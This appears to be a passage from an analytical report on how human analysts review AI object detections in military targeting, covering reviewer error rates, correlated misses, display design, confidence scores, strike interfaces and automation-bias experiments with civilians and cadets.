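At the original threshold, the launcher detector produces 288 alerts, 90 true and 198 false. A careful reviewer keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and rejects 80 percent of the false ones. A deferential reviewer keeps 97 percent of the true alerts but rejects only 30 percent of the false ones.

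| | Launchers kept | Other vehicles kept | Kept alerts that are right | Launchers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Careful reviewer | 81 | 40 | 67% | 19 |
| Deferential reviewer | 87 | 139 | 39% | 13 |

Neither reviewer sees the ten launchers that the detector failed to flag. People who check only alerts can take vehicles off the list but can't add any, so their review raises precision but also removes some real launchers. The careful reviewer more than doubles the share of correct alerts but dismisses nine more launchers.

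A dislike of misses explains only part of the difference between the two reviewers. The deferential reviewer also tells launchers and tractors apart less well, with a d′ of 1.4 against the careful reviewer's 2.1. Someone with a d′ of 2.1 who wanted to keep 97 percent of the launchers could still reject about 60 percent of the false alerts, and 52 percent of the kept alerts would be right. The deferential reviewer's figure is only 39 percent because of the lower d′, as happens when someone barely looks at the image.

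A human check can reduce both false positives and misses if the reviewer sees every image. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services that look for bleeding in brain scans with radiologists who could see the AI's output. The AI alone gave 293 false positives and missed 45 bleeds, while the radiologists gave 4 false positives and missed 12. The radiologists could recover the AI's misses because they read every scan, including those the AI had passed as clear. A targeting cell that opens only flagged images could not recover them. The study also differs from a search for rare targets because about a third of its scans showed bleeds.

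### When the person and the machine fail on the same image

Multiplying the detector's error rate by the reviewer's underestimates how many false alerts pass review, because their errors are not independent. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of ordinary vehicles, and an analyst shown ordinary vehicles at random mistakes 1 percent of them for launchers. Multiplying gives 0.02 percent, or about two of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, but the careful reviewer let through 40. The analyst's 1 percent applies to ordinary vehicles in general, whereas the 198 false alerts are the vehicles that look most like launchers, and the shadow or tarpaulin that misled the detector can also mislead the analyst.

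Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the corrected sum for a person and a machine that each search the same image separately:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the images that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. It is zero if their misses are independent, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

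The mammogram figures from Bernstein and colleagues are detailed enough to calculate the covariance between the model's misses and the radiologists' misses. The model scored 25.8 percent of the 864 cancers below the higher threshold. Radiologists, who had read the images in ordinary practice without this triage, missed 17.1 percent. With independent errors, both would have missed about 38 cancers, but both missed 82. The covariance is about 0.05, which is larger than the joint miss rate expected from independent errors (0.044). Radiologists missed 37 percent of the cancers that the model scored low and 10 percent of those it scored high. The count includes any cancer diagnosed within the following year, so some of the 82 may not have been visible in the original image, which is an extreme case of a poor image that a second reader cannot fix.

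If launchers followed the same pattern as these cancers, an analyst who searched all the unflagged images would miss about four of the ten remaining launchers, instead of the two that the independent calculation predicts.

Correlated errors also limit how much a better detector can help. Suppose half of the 198 false alerts are absurd, like Maven's flying school buses, and the careful reviewer rejects 98 percent of them. The other half are convincing look-alikes, of which the reviewer rejects 62 percent, so the overall rejection rate is still 80 percent. If the developers then eliminate every absurd alert, the detector's precision rises from 31 to 48 percent, which would look like a large improvement in a test report, but the number of false alerts that get past the reviewer falls only from 40 to 38.

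People and AI don't always miss the same targets. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot, the AI did poorly on two of ten cancers and the radiologists on four. One cancer was common to both groups, about the overlap expected by chance. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that the cancers only the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, against 21 for those only people missed. People had more often overlooked a visible lesion, while the AI had more often scored one just too low. These differences are a good reason to combine human and AI readings, although a study of disagreements cannot show how often both miss the same cancer.

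Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, distinguish two kinds of miss. Some happen by chance, and a second look will probably catch them. Others are caused by the scene or the target and tend to recur. A second analyst looking at the same frame mainly helps with the first kind. A radar image, or another satellite pass after the clouds have moved, may help with both.

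### Reliance on alerts and reliance on silence

An operator can depend on an alerting system by acting when it gives an alert and by doing nothing when it stays silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call the first *compliance* and the second *reliance*. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out that too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

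In principle, an analyst should judge alerts and silence separately, relying on each according to how often it is right. The launcher detector's alerts are right 31 percent of the time, and its silence is right 99.9 percent of the time (9,702 times out of 9,712). The analyst therefore has good reason to trust silence, even though the detector misses a tenth of the launchers.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. In this US Army-funded study, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right on 60 percent of trials. In one group the alert's errors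 were all false alarms, and in the other they were all misses. The researchers told both groups which kind of error to expect.

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. After a true alert, students with the perfect aid responded in 0.41 seconds and those with the miss-prone aid in 0.37. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 that students with no aid needed for the same failures. Their d′ was also the lowest of the four groups, at 2.04 compared with 3.03 for students with no aid. They had apparently started to double-check each alert, but they still agreed with about a third of the false ones.

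Participants whose aid gave false alarms but no misses also tracked the moving target worse than the unaided group while the aid was silent, although its silence was never wrong. Misses made participants rely less only on the aid's silence, whereas false alarms made them rely less on both its silence and its alarms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a false alarm is obvious and annoying, so it lowers trust in the whole system, while a miss may pass unnoticed. In an earlier eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the raw data and away from other tasks.

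The experiment had only eight people per group, and the gauge failed on half the trials. In the false-alarm group, 56 percent of alerts were right, compared with only 31 percent for the launcher detector. In the miss-prone group, the gauge had failed in 44 percent of the trials without an alert, and the students caught nearly all of those failures. Analysts would hardly learn to do the same if only one in a thousand of the images their detector left unflagged contained a target.

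In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested rarer targets by having 152 students search mammograms, a tenth of which contained a simulated cancer, with an aid that was right two-thirds of the time. Overall, students missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged the image and gave more false alarms when it had. This difference in misses was larger when the aid displayed an all-clear on every unflagged image than when it displayed nothing. In one of the four versions, students missed more cancers after an alert, and the researchers could not explain why.

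A reader can look at the image and still fail to report a feature that the tool has not marked, so complacency need not be the cause. Alberdi and colleagues describe a reader who would report a borderline feature when working alone, but who demands stronger evidence if the tool has not marked it.

### Searching for something rare

People adopt a stricter criterion for reporting targets when targets are rare, even without machine assistance. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching displays that resembled airport baggage scans missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar effect when people looked for tools among toys, fruit and clothing. As the share of displays with a tool fell from 50 percent to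 2 percent, misses rose from 10 percent to 31 percent and false alarms fell from 0.70 percent to 0.06 percent. Calculated from those averages, d′ is 3.7 in both conditions, which means people could distinguish tools from other objects equally well but were much less willing to report a tool when tools were rare.

That pattern is general. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity.

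Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. Fleck and Mitroff blamed hasty key presses. When they let people correct their previous answer, misses were 4 percent for common targets and 10 percent for rare ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that group had only ten people, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a long search to ask what they were thinking about. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of target rarity.

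Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1 percent of cases there were positive, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half were positive, they missed 12 percent. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but one would expect people to try harder with what they believe are real patients.

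The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for a targeting cell. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and targeting staff seldom get that feedback. Small studies also tended to report the largest effects. But the figures may also understate the problem, because most of the studies used targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and real targets can be much rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reported extremely low detection rates for the rarest items.

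How rare targets are among the vehicles a reviewer sees depends on the alert threshold. In the launcher example, an analyst who searches all the imagery sees one launcher in every 100 vehicles. An analyst who sees only alerts sees 31 in every 100, or 12 if the commander lowers the threshold to catch 97 launchers. Seeing a smaller share of launchers could make the analyst more likely to reject alerts. If the analyst then kept 83.5 percent of true alerts instead of 90 percent, the cell would find the same 81 launchers as before but have to sort through about 500 more false alarms.

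## How the display steers attention and trust

Designers must also choose how to show detections that pass the threshold. A box can be bright or faint, a label can appear with or without a score, and the list of available weapons can be one click away or on a separate system. Experiments with soldiers suggest that these choices affect what people notice and which figures they are willing to call an enemy.

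### What a box reveals and what it hides

In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets. The display cued only some of the targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75 percent of the time.

The cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Psychologists call this *attentional narrowing*, or tunnelling. Less reliable cues helped less and caused less narrowing. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that people noticed an unexpected target beside a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. Presumably they had learned to keep looking around.

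In a related experiment, an arrow pointed towards half of the ordinary targets. The unexpected target was a nuclear device, which participants were told to report before anything else. They were still more likely to detect the ordinary targets than the device, so telling people that a target is important doesn't make up for it being unexpected.

A better detector may not reduce the number of targets missed if analysts trust it more and search less carefully. Suppose a detector leaves 20 launchers unmarked, and an analyst who doesn't fully trust it spots 60 percent of them, missing eight. An improved detector leaves only ten unmarked, but if the analyst now trusts the boxes and spots just 20 percent of those ten, eight launchers still go unseen. These numbers are invented, and a real improvement might well outweigh the loss of vigilance, but testing the detector alone would not reveal that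 loss.

Yeh and Wickens also varied how realistic the terrain looked. When the cues were reliable, people relied on them more if the terrain looked more realistic, although the realism did not make the cues more accurate. A sharp three-dimensional map may have the same effect on an analyst.

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022), a later US Army experiment, found almost no narrowing of attention. Forty soldiers wearing virtual-reality headsets guarded a simulated checkpoint. In each trial, a figure walked towards them, and they had to judge from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The headset drew a yellow box around the walking figure, gave it a soft yellow glow, or added nothing. It also marked about a third of the civilians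 in the street by mistake, to mimic a real detector's false alarms.

The soldiers made about as many friend-or-enemy errors with the marks as without them, which is unsurprising because the marks didn't indicate allegiance. They reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows, and neither kind of mark made much difference overall. But these civilians appeared in about 80 percent of trials, always in one of the same four windows, and they moved slightly, which made them easier to spot. So the result doesn't contradict Yeh and Wickens. People can apparently watch a marked object and a second one they expect to see. The situation of an analyst who has orders to find launchers and overlooks an ambulance parked nearby is closer to the earlier experiment.

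In the moving scene, a soft glow may have narrowed attention more than a hard-edged box. Designers had hoped it would narrow attention less, as it had in searches of still images. Soldiers with the glow responded 81 percent of the time when a civilian appeared while they were looking at the walking figure, and 90 percent of the time when the civilian's appearance did not depend on where they were looking. Several soldiers also said that the glow hurt their eyes. Gardony and colleagues blame its grainy, flickering appearance, so a better-drawn glow might do better.

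Strong cues are also a problem when they point to the wrong place. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested several kinds of headset cue that were sometimes wrong. Their title suggests that the quality that makes a cue fast to follow can also make it hard to ignore.

### Colours and labels

Maven outlines possible targets in yellow. In NATO's standard map symbols, yellow means "unknown", red means hostile and blue means friendly. Yellow is therefore a sensible choice for an object that nobody has checked yet. A red box would imply that the object belongs to the enemy, which a detector trained to recognise vehicles cannot establish. If the software turns the box red only after an analyst has confirmed the object's identity, the colour records a human decision.

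A text label such as "launcher" above the box changes the analyst's task from working out what the object is to checking whether it is a launcher. It is then easy to look only for features that fit.

A Canadian experiment offers some indirect evidence that words read beforehand can bias identification. Bryant (2009) describes it in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of a defence research project. Twenty-eight reservists patrolled a virtual village and decided whether each figure they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some rounds, they read a text warning of a general threat. After the warning they reported more enemies, but they did not become significantly better at detecting real ones, and false alarms rose slightly. In signal detection terms, the warning seems to have lowered their criterion for reporting an enemy without improving their sensitivity. A display label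 is more specific than a general warning and may be correct, but people also read it before they have examined the object.

One remedy is to make the label only as precise as the evidence supports. If "truck" and "armoured vehicle" score almost the same, the screen could show both names, or just "large vehicle". The analyst then has to look for features that distinguish the two. This makes the map less useful, because a commander searching for armoured vehicles cannot filter by a class that the software has not assigned.

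### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

The most careful experiments on reliability displays concern an aid that reads radio-style replies instead of images. When a soldier aims a rifle at a figure, a device on the weapon sends a laser query, and a working transponder on a friend's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. Soldiers therefore have to learn how to interpret the lack of a reply, which is a form of "unknown".

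How likely a silent figure is to be an enemy depends on how often transponders fail and on how many friends and enemies are nearby. If transponders fail 20 percent of the time, then among 50 friends and 50 enemies, 10 friends and 50 enemies give no reply, so a silent figure is five times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. Among 80 friends and 20 enemies, 16 friends and 20 enemies give no reply, and a silent figure is only 1.25 times as likely to be an enemy. With the same device, a soldier who shoots at silent figures would hit a friend about one time in six in the first case and nearly half the time in the second.

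Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) measured reliance by comparing each participant's criterion for shooting with the best possible one, which they could calculate because they knew the proportion of enemies and the value of each outcome in their simulation. The difference showed whether the participant relied on the aid too much or too little, which a questionnaire about trust cannot show.

Participants trusted aids they believed were reliable, and relied on aids they trusted. However, Bryant reports that they had difficulty estimating the aid's actual reliability. When the researchers told them what it was, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was switched on and how its answer appeared affected people's trust but generally not their reliance. Asking users whether they trust a new display may therefore tell a designer little about how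 they will use it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested whether to show an aid's reliability in the same mark as its answer or separately. They also compared a gauge with a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one mark showed both the answer and its reliability. The dimming graphic helped them tell enemies from friends better than the gauge did. A likely reason for the first result is that people deciding whether to shoot don't have time to look at a separate display.

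These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the aid's true reliability because they had programmed it. An army that moves a detector from desert to snow may not know how reliable it is there for weeks. If the screen still shows the desert figure, a soldier who has learned to match their trust to that figure will be relying on a wrong number.

### Confidence scores for each object

A reliability figure describes the system in general, whereas a confidence score describes one detection. The score should be more useful, because it could help an analyst accept a correct label and reject an incorrect one on the same screen. For this to work, scores must be higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones, and the analyst must know how to interpret them.

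A number such as 0.87 is compact and easy to compare, but many people misread probabilities. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, review evidence that "1 out of 10" communicates better than a percentage, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. Even experts often misunderstand error bars. A category such as "high" or "medium" takes less effort to read, but it hides the cut-off. Scores of 0.79 and 0.81 may fall into different categories although the difference is almost meaningless.

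Shading shows doubt by changing the box itself, for instance by blurring its edges. In a comparison by MacEachren and colleagues, cited in the same review, people rated fuzziness the most intuitive of six ways to show uncertainty and transparency the least. But a faint box is harder to notice, and a doubtful launcher needs a closer look than an obvious one, so fading its box draws attention away from where it is needed. Keeping the box clear and shading a small mark attached to it would be safer.

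The software can also label an object "unknown" when no class scores high enough. This keeps the display from showing a weak guess as a confident label, but it leaves more work for the analyst. It also brings back the problem of the silent transponder, because people may start treating "unknown" as a kind of "enemy".

Some evidence, including the Canadian work with the dimming graphic, suggests that graded information helps people discriminate. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) also found that graded marks reduced attentional narrowing in a task modelled on computer-aided medical diagnosis. The results are less encouraging for soldiers making quick decisions about people.

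Gardony, Whitig and Okano used the simulated checkpoint again with 36 soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. This time every walking figure had a box, and in two of the three rounds a threat score appeared above it, ranging from "100 percent friendly" to "100 percent enemy". One version of the score was a bar that filled up, and the other was a row of ten dots. The score changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

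Neither version of the scores had much effect on the overall error rate, although the researchers had expected the scores to reduce errors and the dots to work best. But the scores changed the kind of error soldiers made about distant figures. For each answer, the table gives the estimated share that was wrong when the camouflage pattern was unmixed, which made it easiest to identify.

| Where the figure started | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
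|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres away | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 metres away | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 metres away | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 metres away | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only a box, soldiers were cautious about saying "enemy", perhaps because their training stresses not shooting their own side. When they did say it, they were usually right. With the dots, that caution disappeared for figures that started farther away, and a third of the "enemy" answers were wrong. The bar also removed the caution. The estimates are rough, and the plausible ranges for the error rates with the box (18 percent) and the dots (33 percent) overlap, but the direction is worrying. Soldiers seem to have relied on the score most when they could not see well, which was also when it was least accurate.

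The display seems to have raised acceptance without improving judgement. The result may differ from that of the Canadian studies partly because the displays showed different things. Neyedli and colleagues showed soldiers how far to trust the aid's answer, while the bar and dots showed the answer itself in graded form. Eight filled dots out of ten look a lot like an instruction to treat the figure as an enemy. The checkpoint task was also a fast game with points, in which soldiers took an average of 3.3 seconds to answer. More time or training might have helped them use the scores better.

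### Explanations

An explanation display is meant to show why the software chose a label. The most common kind for images is a heat map, which colours the pixels that most affected the result. Another kind lists evidence in words, such as "long tube, eight wheels, warm engine".

A heat map can expose some mistakes. If the bright area lies on a shadow beside the vehicle, the analyst has good reason to doubt the label. But if it lies on the vehicle, the analyst learns only that the vehicle's pixels influenced the result. When a detector labels a tractor "launcher", the heat map may well highlight the tractor, which looks reassuring but doesn't help the analyst tell whether the vehicle is a tractor or a launcher.

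Some heat maps don't reflect what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained models' weights with random numbers and found that several popular methods still produced similar-looking maps. Those methods were largely tracing edges in the picture. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write that the explainability of object detectors depends heavily on the model and its training data, and often degrades when the images change. If they are right, explanations are likely to be least reliable in new terrain, where analysts most need them.

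A label is easier to check when the display lists the evidence for it. An analyst who reads "warm engine" can open the thermal image to see whether the engine is warm. However, a language model can write a plausible list for a wrong label, and the listed items may not have affected the detector's output. The list is most useful if each item links to raw data that the detector did not use.

Better evidence that explanations raise acceptance comes from outside the military. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The advice improved their performance. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. These were text tasks, and a heat map that reveals an absurd mistake at a glance could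 have a different effect.

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair a system. A soldier needs to predict when the system will fail and can do so without knowing why, much as a handler can work with a military animal without fully understanding its behaviour. Wood also fears that commanders will assume an explainable system makes fewer mistakes and will put less effort into training people to work with it.

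This argument is persuasive in the gunner's case, because a gunner can learn how the detector tends to behave in a few weeks of practice, but less so for an analyst in a targeting cell, who seldom finds out which labels were wrong. A poor explanation is still a risk for that analyst, but Wood's alternative is hard to achieve without organised feedback.

### The date and source of the image

A detection describes the scene at the moment the sensor recorded it. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away half an hour later. A building's use can also change, and a warehouse can become a shelter between two satellite passes. An analyst can therefore identify every object in an old image correctly and still be wrong about what is there now.

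A shared map makes it easier to overlook the age and source of a detection. In documentation quoted by CSIS, Palantir promises users "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", but a map that updates every second can still contain a detection from yesterday. If a box from live drone video and a box from a day-old satellite image have the same colour and thickness, the user can't tell from their appearance which is current. The separate systems that Maven replaced were clumsy, but an analyst who fetched a printout from the satellite terminal knew where it came from.

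Two boxes on the same vehicle are not independent evidence if they come from two models that processed the same photograph. The analyst can tell only if the display shows which sensor took the image used for each box, and when. The display should also name the model version, so that if a unit learns that one model fails in snow, it can find every detection that model produced.

The Canadian finding about integrated displays suggests putting the image's age next to the label instead of in a menu. "Launcher, 3 h old" takes barely longer to read than "launcher". Designers could also fade old detections, but this would combine age and confidence in one visual signal, so an analyst could not tell a doubtful new detection from a certain old one. The blue outlines around protected sites need dates too, and a missing outline may just mean that nobody has updated the records.

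### From a detection to a strike option

In the Maven Smart System, a user can go from a box to a ranked list of weapons without leaving the map. Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, warned about this sort of convenience in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), arguing that an interface can become a *moral buffer*, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from their actions. The argument has three parts. Physical and emotional distance make it easier to harm someone. People tend to treat computers as agents, so they can assign computers part of the blame. And when a system has usually been right, its recommendations become the default, until the person is effectively approving the computer's decisions.

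To illustrate the effect of distance, Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 percent did when the person was out of sight. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. She criticizes the interface of a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, arguing that it makes planning a lethal mission feel like a game.

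Distance is the least certain part of this argument for modern targeting. A drone operator may watch a person for hours, in far more detail than an artillery crew saw, so a video feed can restore some of the visual contact that Milgram's remote condition removed. But this depends on what the screen shows, because a user comparing three aircraft by fuel needs and time to strike is no longer looking at the person.

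Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, test more directly how an interface affects responsibility. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, six possible actions appeared and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Support software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one group with six choices and others with four, two or one. The software left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

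People with one available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups, but felt less responsible for the crash and felt they had understood the situation less well. People with two actions felt as responsible as those with six, but their choices were not significantly more accurate. Limiting the options therefore improved decisions only when it left no real choice. People with one action could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

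These people were arguably right to feel less responsible, since they had less control. The study does not show that they would have been less careful if the software had made mistakes earlier. But it gives some support to Cummings's concern about interfaces on which the only practical choice is to approve. A ranked list of weapons does not solve this problem, because it offers several ways to carry out a strike but no choice about whether to strike at all. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which make a person look responsible without giving them meaningful control.

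The case for a single shared screen is still strong. If staff copy a target's coordinates by hand through eight systems, and each transfer has a 0.5 percent chance of error, about 4 percent of targets will have at least one mistake. The person who picks the weapon may also receive a grid reference without the image, the analyst's doubts or the location of the nearest school. CSIS notes that decision-makers need information about civilians as well as friendly forces, and a shared map can keep that information attached to the target throughout. Returning to manual copying would bring back these errors and would not necessarily make anyone think harder about the target.

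Cummings's advice partly supports the single screen. People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, so she suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. But a second person might notice a mistake. A unit can get some of both benefits by keeping all the data on one screen and making named individuals responsible for separate decisions. One person confirms what the object is and another approves the strike, without either having to retype anything.

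### One detection on two screens

Suppose a satellite image shows a long vehicle beside a barn in the snow. The detector's scores are 0.71 for "missile launcher" and 0.64 for "heavy truck". The image is three hours old, and the detector was trained mostly on desert images.

On one screen, a thick red box surrounds a vehicle under the words "MISSILE LAUNCHER 71%", and the rest of the image is slightly dimmed. The time the image was taken is in a menu, and the score for "heavy truck" is not shown. A large button under the picture opens a list of three aircraft, with the fastest already selected. To reject the detection, the analyst has to open a form and type a reason.

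On the other screen, a thin yellow outline leaves the whole vehicle visible, and the analyst can hide it with one key. The label reads "launcher or heavy truck, 3 h old". Beside it are the names of the satellite and the model, and a note that 12 of the last 20 such labels in snow were right. The surrounding village is shown at normal brightness. Three buttons of equal size are marked "launcher", "not a launcher" and "can't tell", and the last one requests a new image. The list of aircraft opens only after a second person has confirmed the identification, and appears next to the original picture and the dated records of nearby protected sites.

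The second screen draws on the findings about narrowing and integrated reliability displays, but it takes longer to use. If an analyst needs 5 seconds per alert on the first screen and 40 on the second, checking 288 alerts takes 24 minutes on the first and more than three hours on the second. A gunner could not use most of the second screen, and a gunner's display might have room only for the thin outline, a short label and a small mark that dims when the system is less reliable.

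## Experiments on whether operators follow the machine

When an analyst accepts a wrong label, the detector may have misled her, or she may have looked carefully and made the same mistake on her own. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know the right answer and what the analyst would have said without help. Experimenters usually ask for a first answer, show the machine's advice and then ask again. If the only possible answers are "launcher" and "tractor", four situations can arise.

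| First answer | Machine's advice | If the person switches | If the person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Makes a commission error | Resists bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts a correction | Misses a correction |
| Right | Right | Drops a right answer that the machine shares | Stays right |
| Wrong | Wrong | Becomes right against the advice | Stays wrong |

Only the top two rows test reliance, because the person and the machine agree in the others. Some studies report a plain switching rate, which mixes good changes with bad ones.

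A commission error isn't always a sign of automation bias. If an analyst is right 60 percent of the time and an independent detector 90 percent, she should go with the detector whenever they disagree, because this will correct her in 36 percent of all cases and mislead her in only 6 percent.

### Civilians identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on military identification, tested 9,000 adult civilians, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

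In most rounds, a "team member" then offered its own identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether its advice was right. They also told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

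Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. They switched more often in the harder rounds and when they had done badly in practice. With AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, while those with perfect scores switched 18 percent of the time. If the adviser was well tested, participants switched more often after advice from a human than from an AI, but if it was still in training, they switched more often after advice from an AI.

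The "curve" in the title relates switching to how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated that people at the bottom switched 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent at the top. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

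The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it counts a switch from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong. Its falling end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. A smaller analysis in the same study comes closer to measuring good judgement. It looked at people who had done badly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches between right and wrong answers were improvements, the same share as someone would achieve by following random advice. Among those with the most, nearly 70 percent were improvements.

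The advice was random, or close to it, because the researchers made it right or wrong by chance. The participants did little better than chance themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 percent, even though each question had only two possible answers and there was no time limit. Many evidently hadn't understood the task or weren't trying hard. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested algorithm, and these participants weren't told that the advice was essentially random.

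### Cadets and civilians on the same task

Three years after that survey, the researchers repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). They invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

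To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, when participants could check the answer against the guide. The table gives their counts, with the third row calculated from them.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
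| Same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0 and 18.2 percent figures describe much the same behaviour. For the lower figure, Kahn and colleagues divided the errors by all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For the higher one, they used only rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rate because the AI was wrong about half the time. Adjusting statistically for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and background in AI changed very little. The higher figure better measures how often wrong advice misled people. By either measure, it misled the cadets less than half as often.

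The comparison can't show why the cadets and civilians differed. The cadets were far better at the task, with an average practice score of 77 percent against 52 percent for the civilians, and a person who can identify the aircraft needs less advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, and the civilians' lower average may reflect poor effort as much as poor ability. Cadets responding to a course director's request probably paid more attention than civilians filling in an online survey.

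The time between the surveys is another problem. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by May 2025 many students had presumably seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point is fair with regard to skill, but willingness to accept advice from an AI could still have changed. The civilians also came from nine countries, whereas the cadets were at an American academy. A new survey of American students would resolve much of this uncertainty at little cost.

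Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as an effect of training. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, against 0.25 for the civilians. But the study had no group of untrained cadets, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the result. Two of their findings count against AI education as the main explanation. In the adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also switched about half as often as the civilians when the adviser was human, so their resistance was not specific to machines. General confidence or skill would explain both findings more simply.

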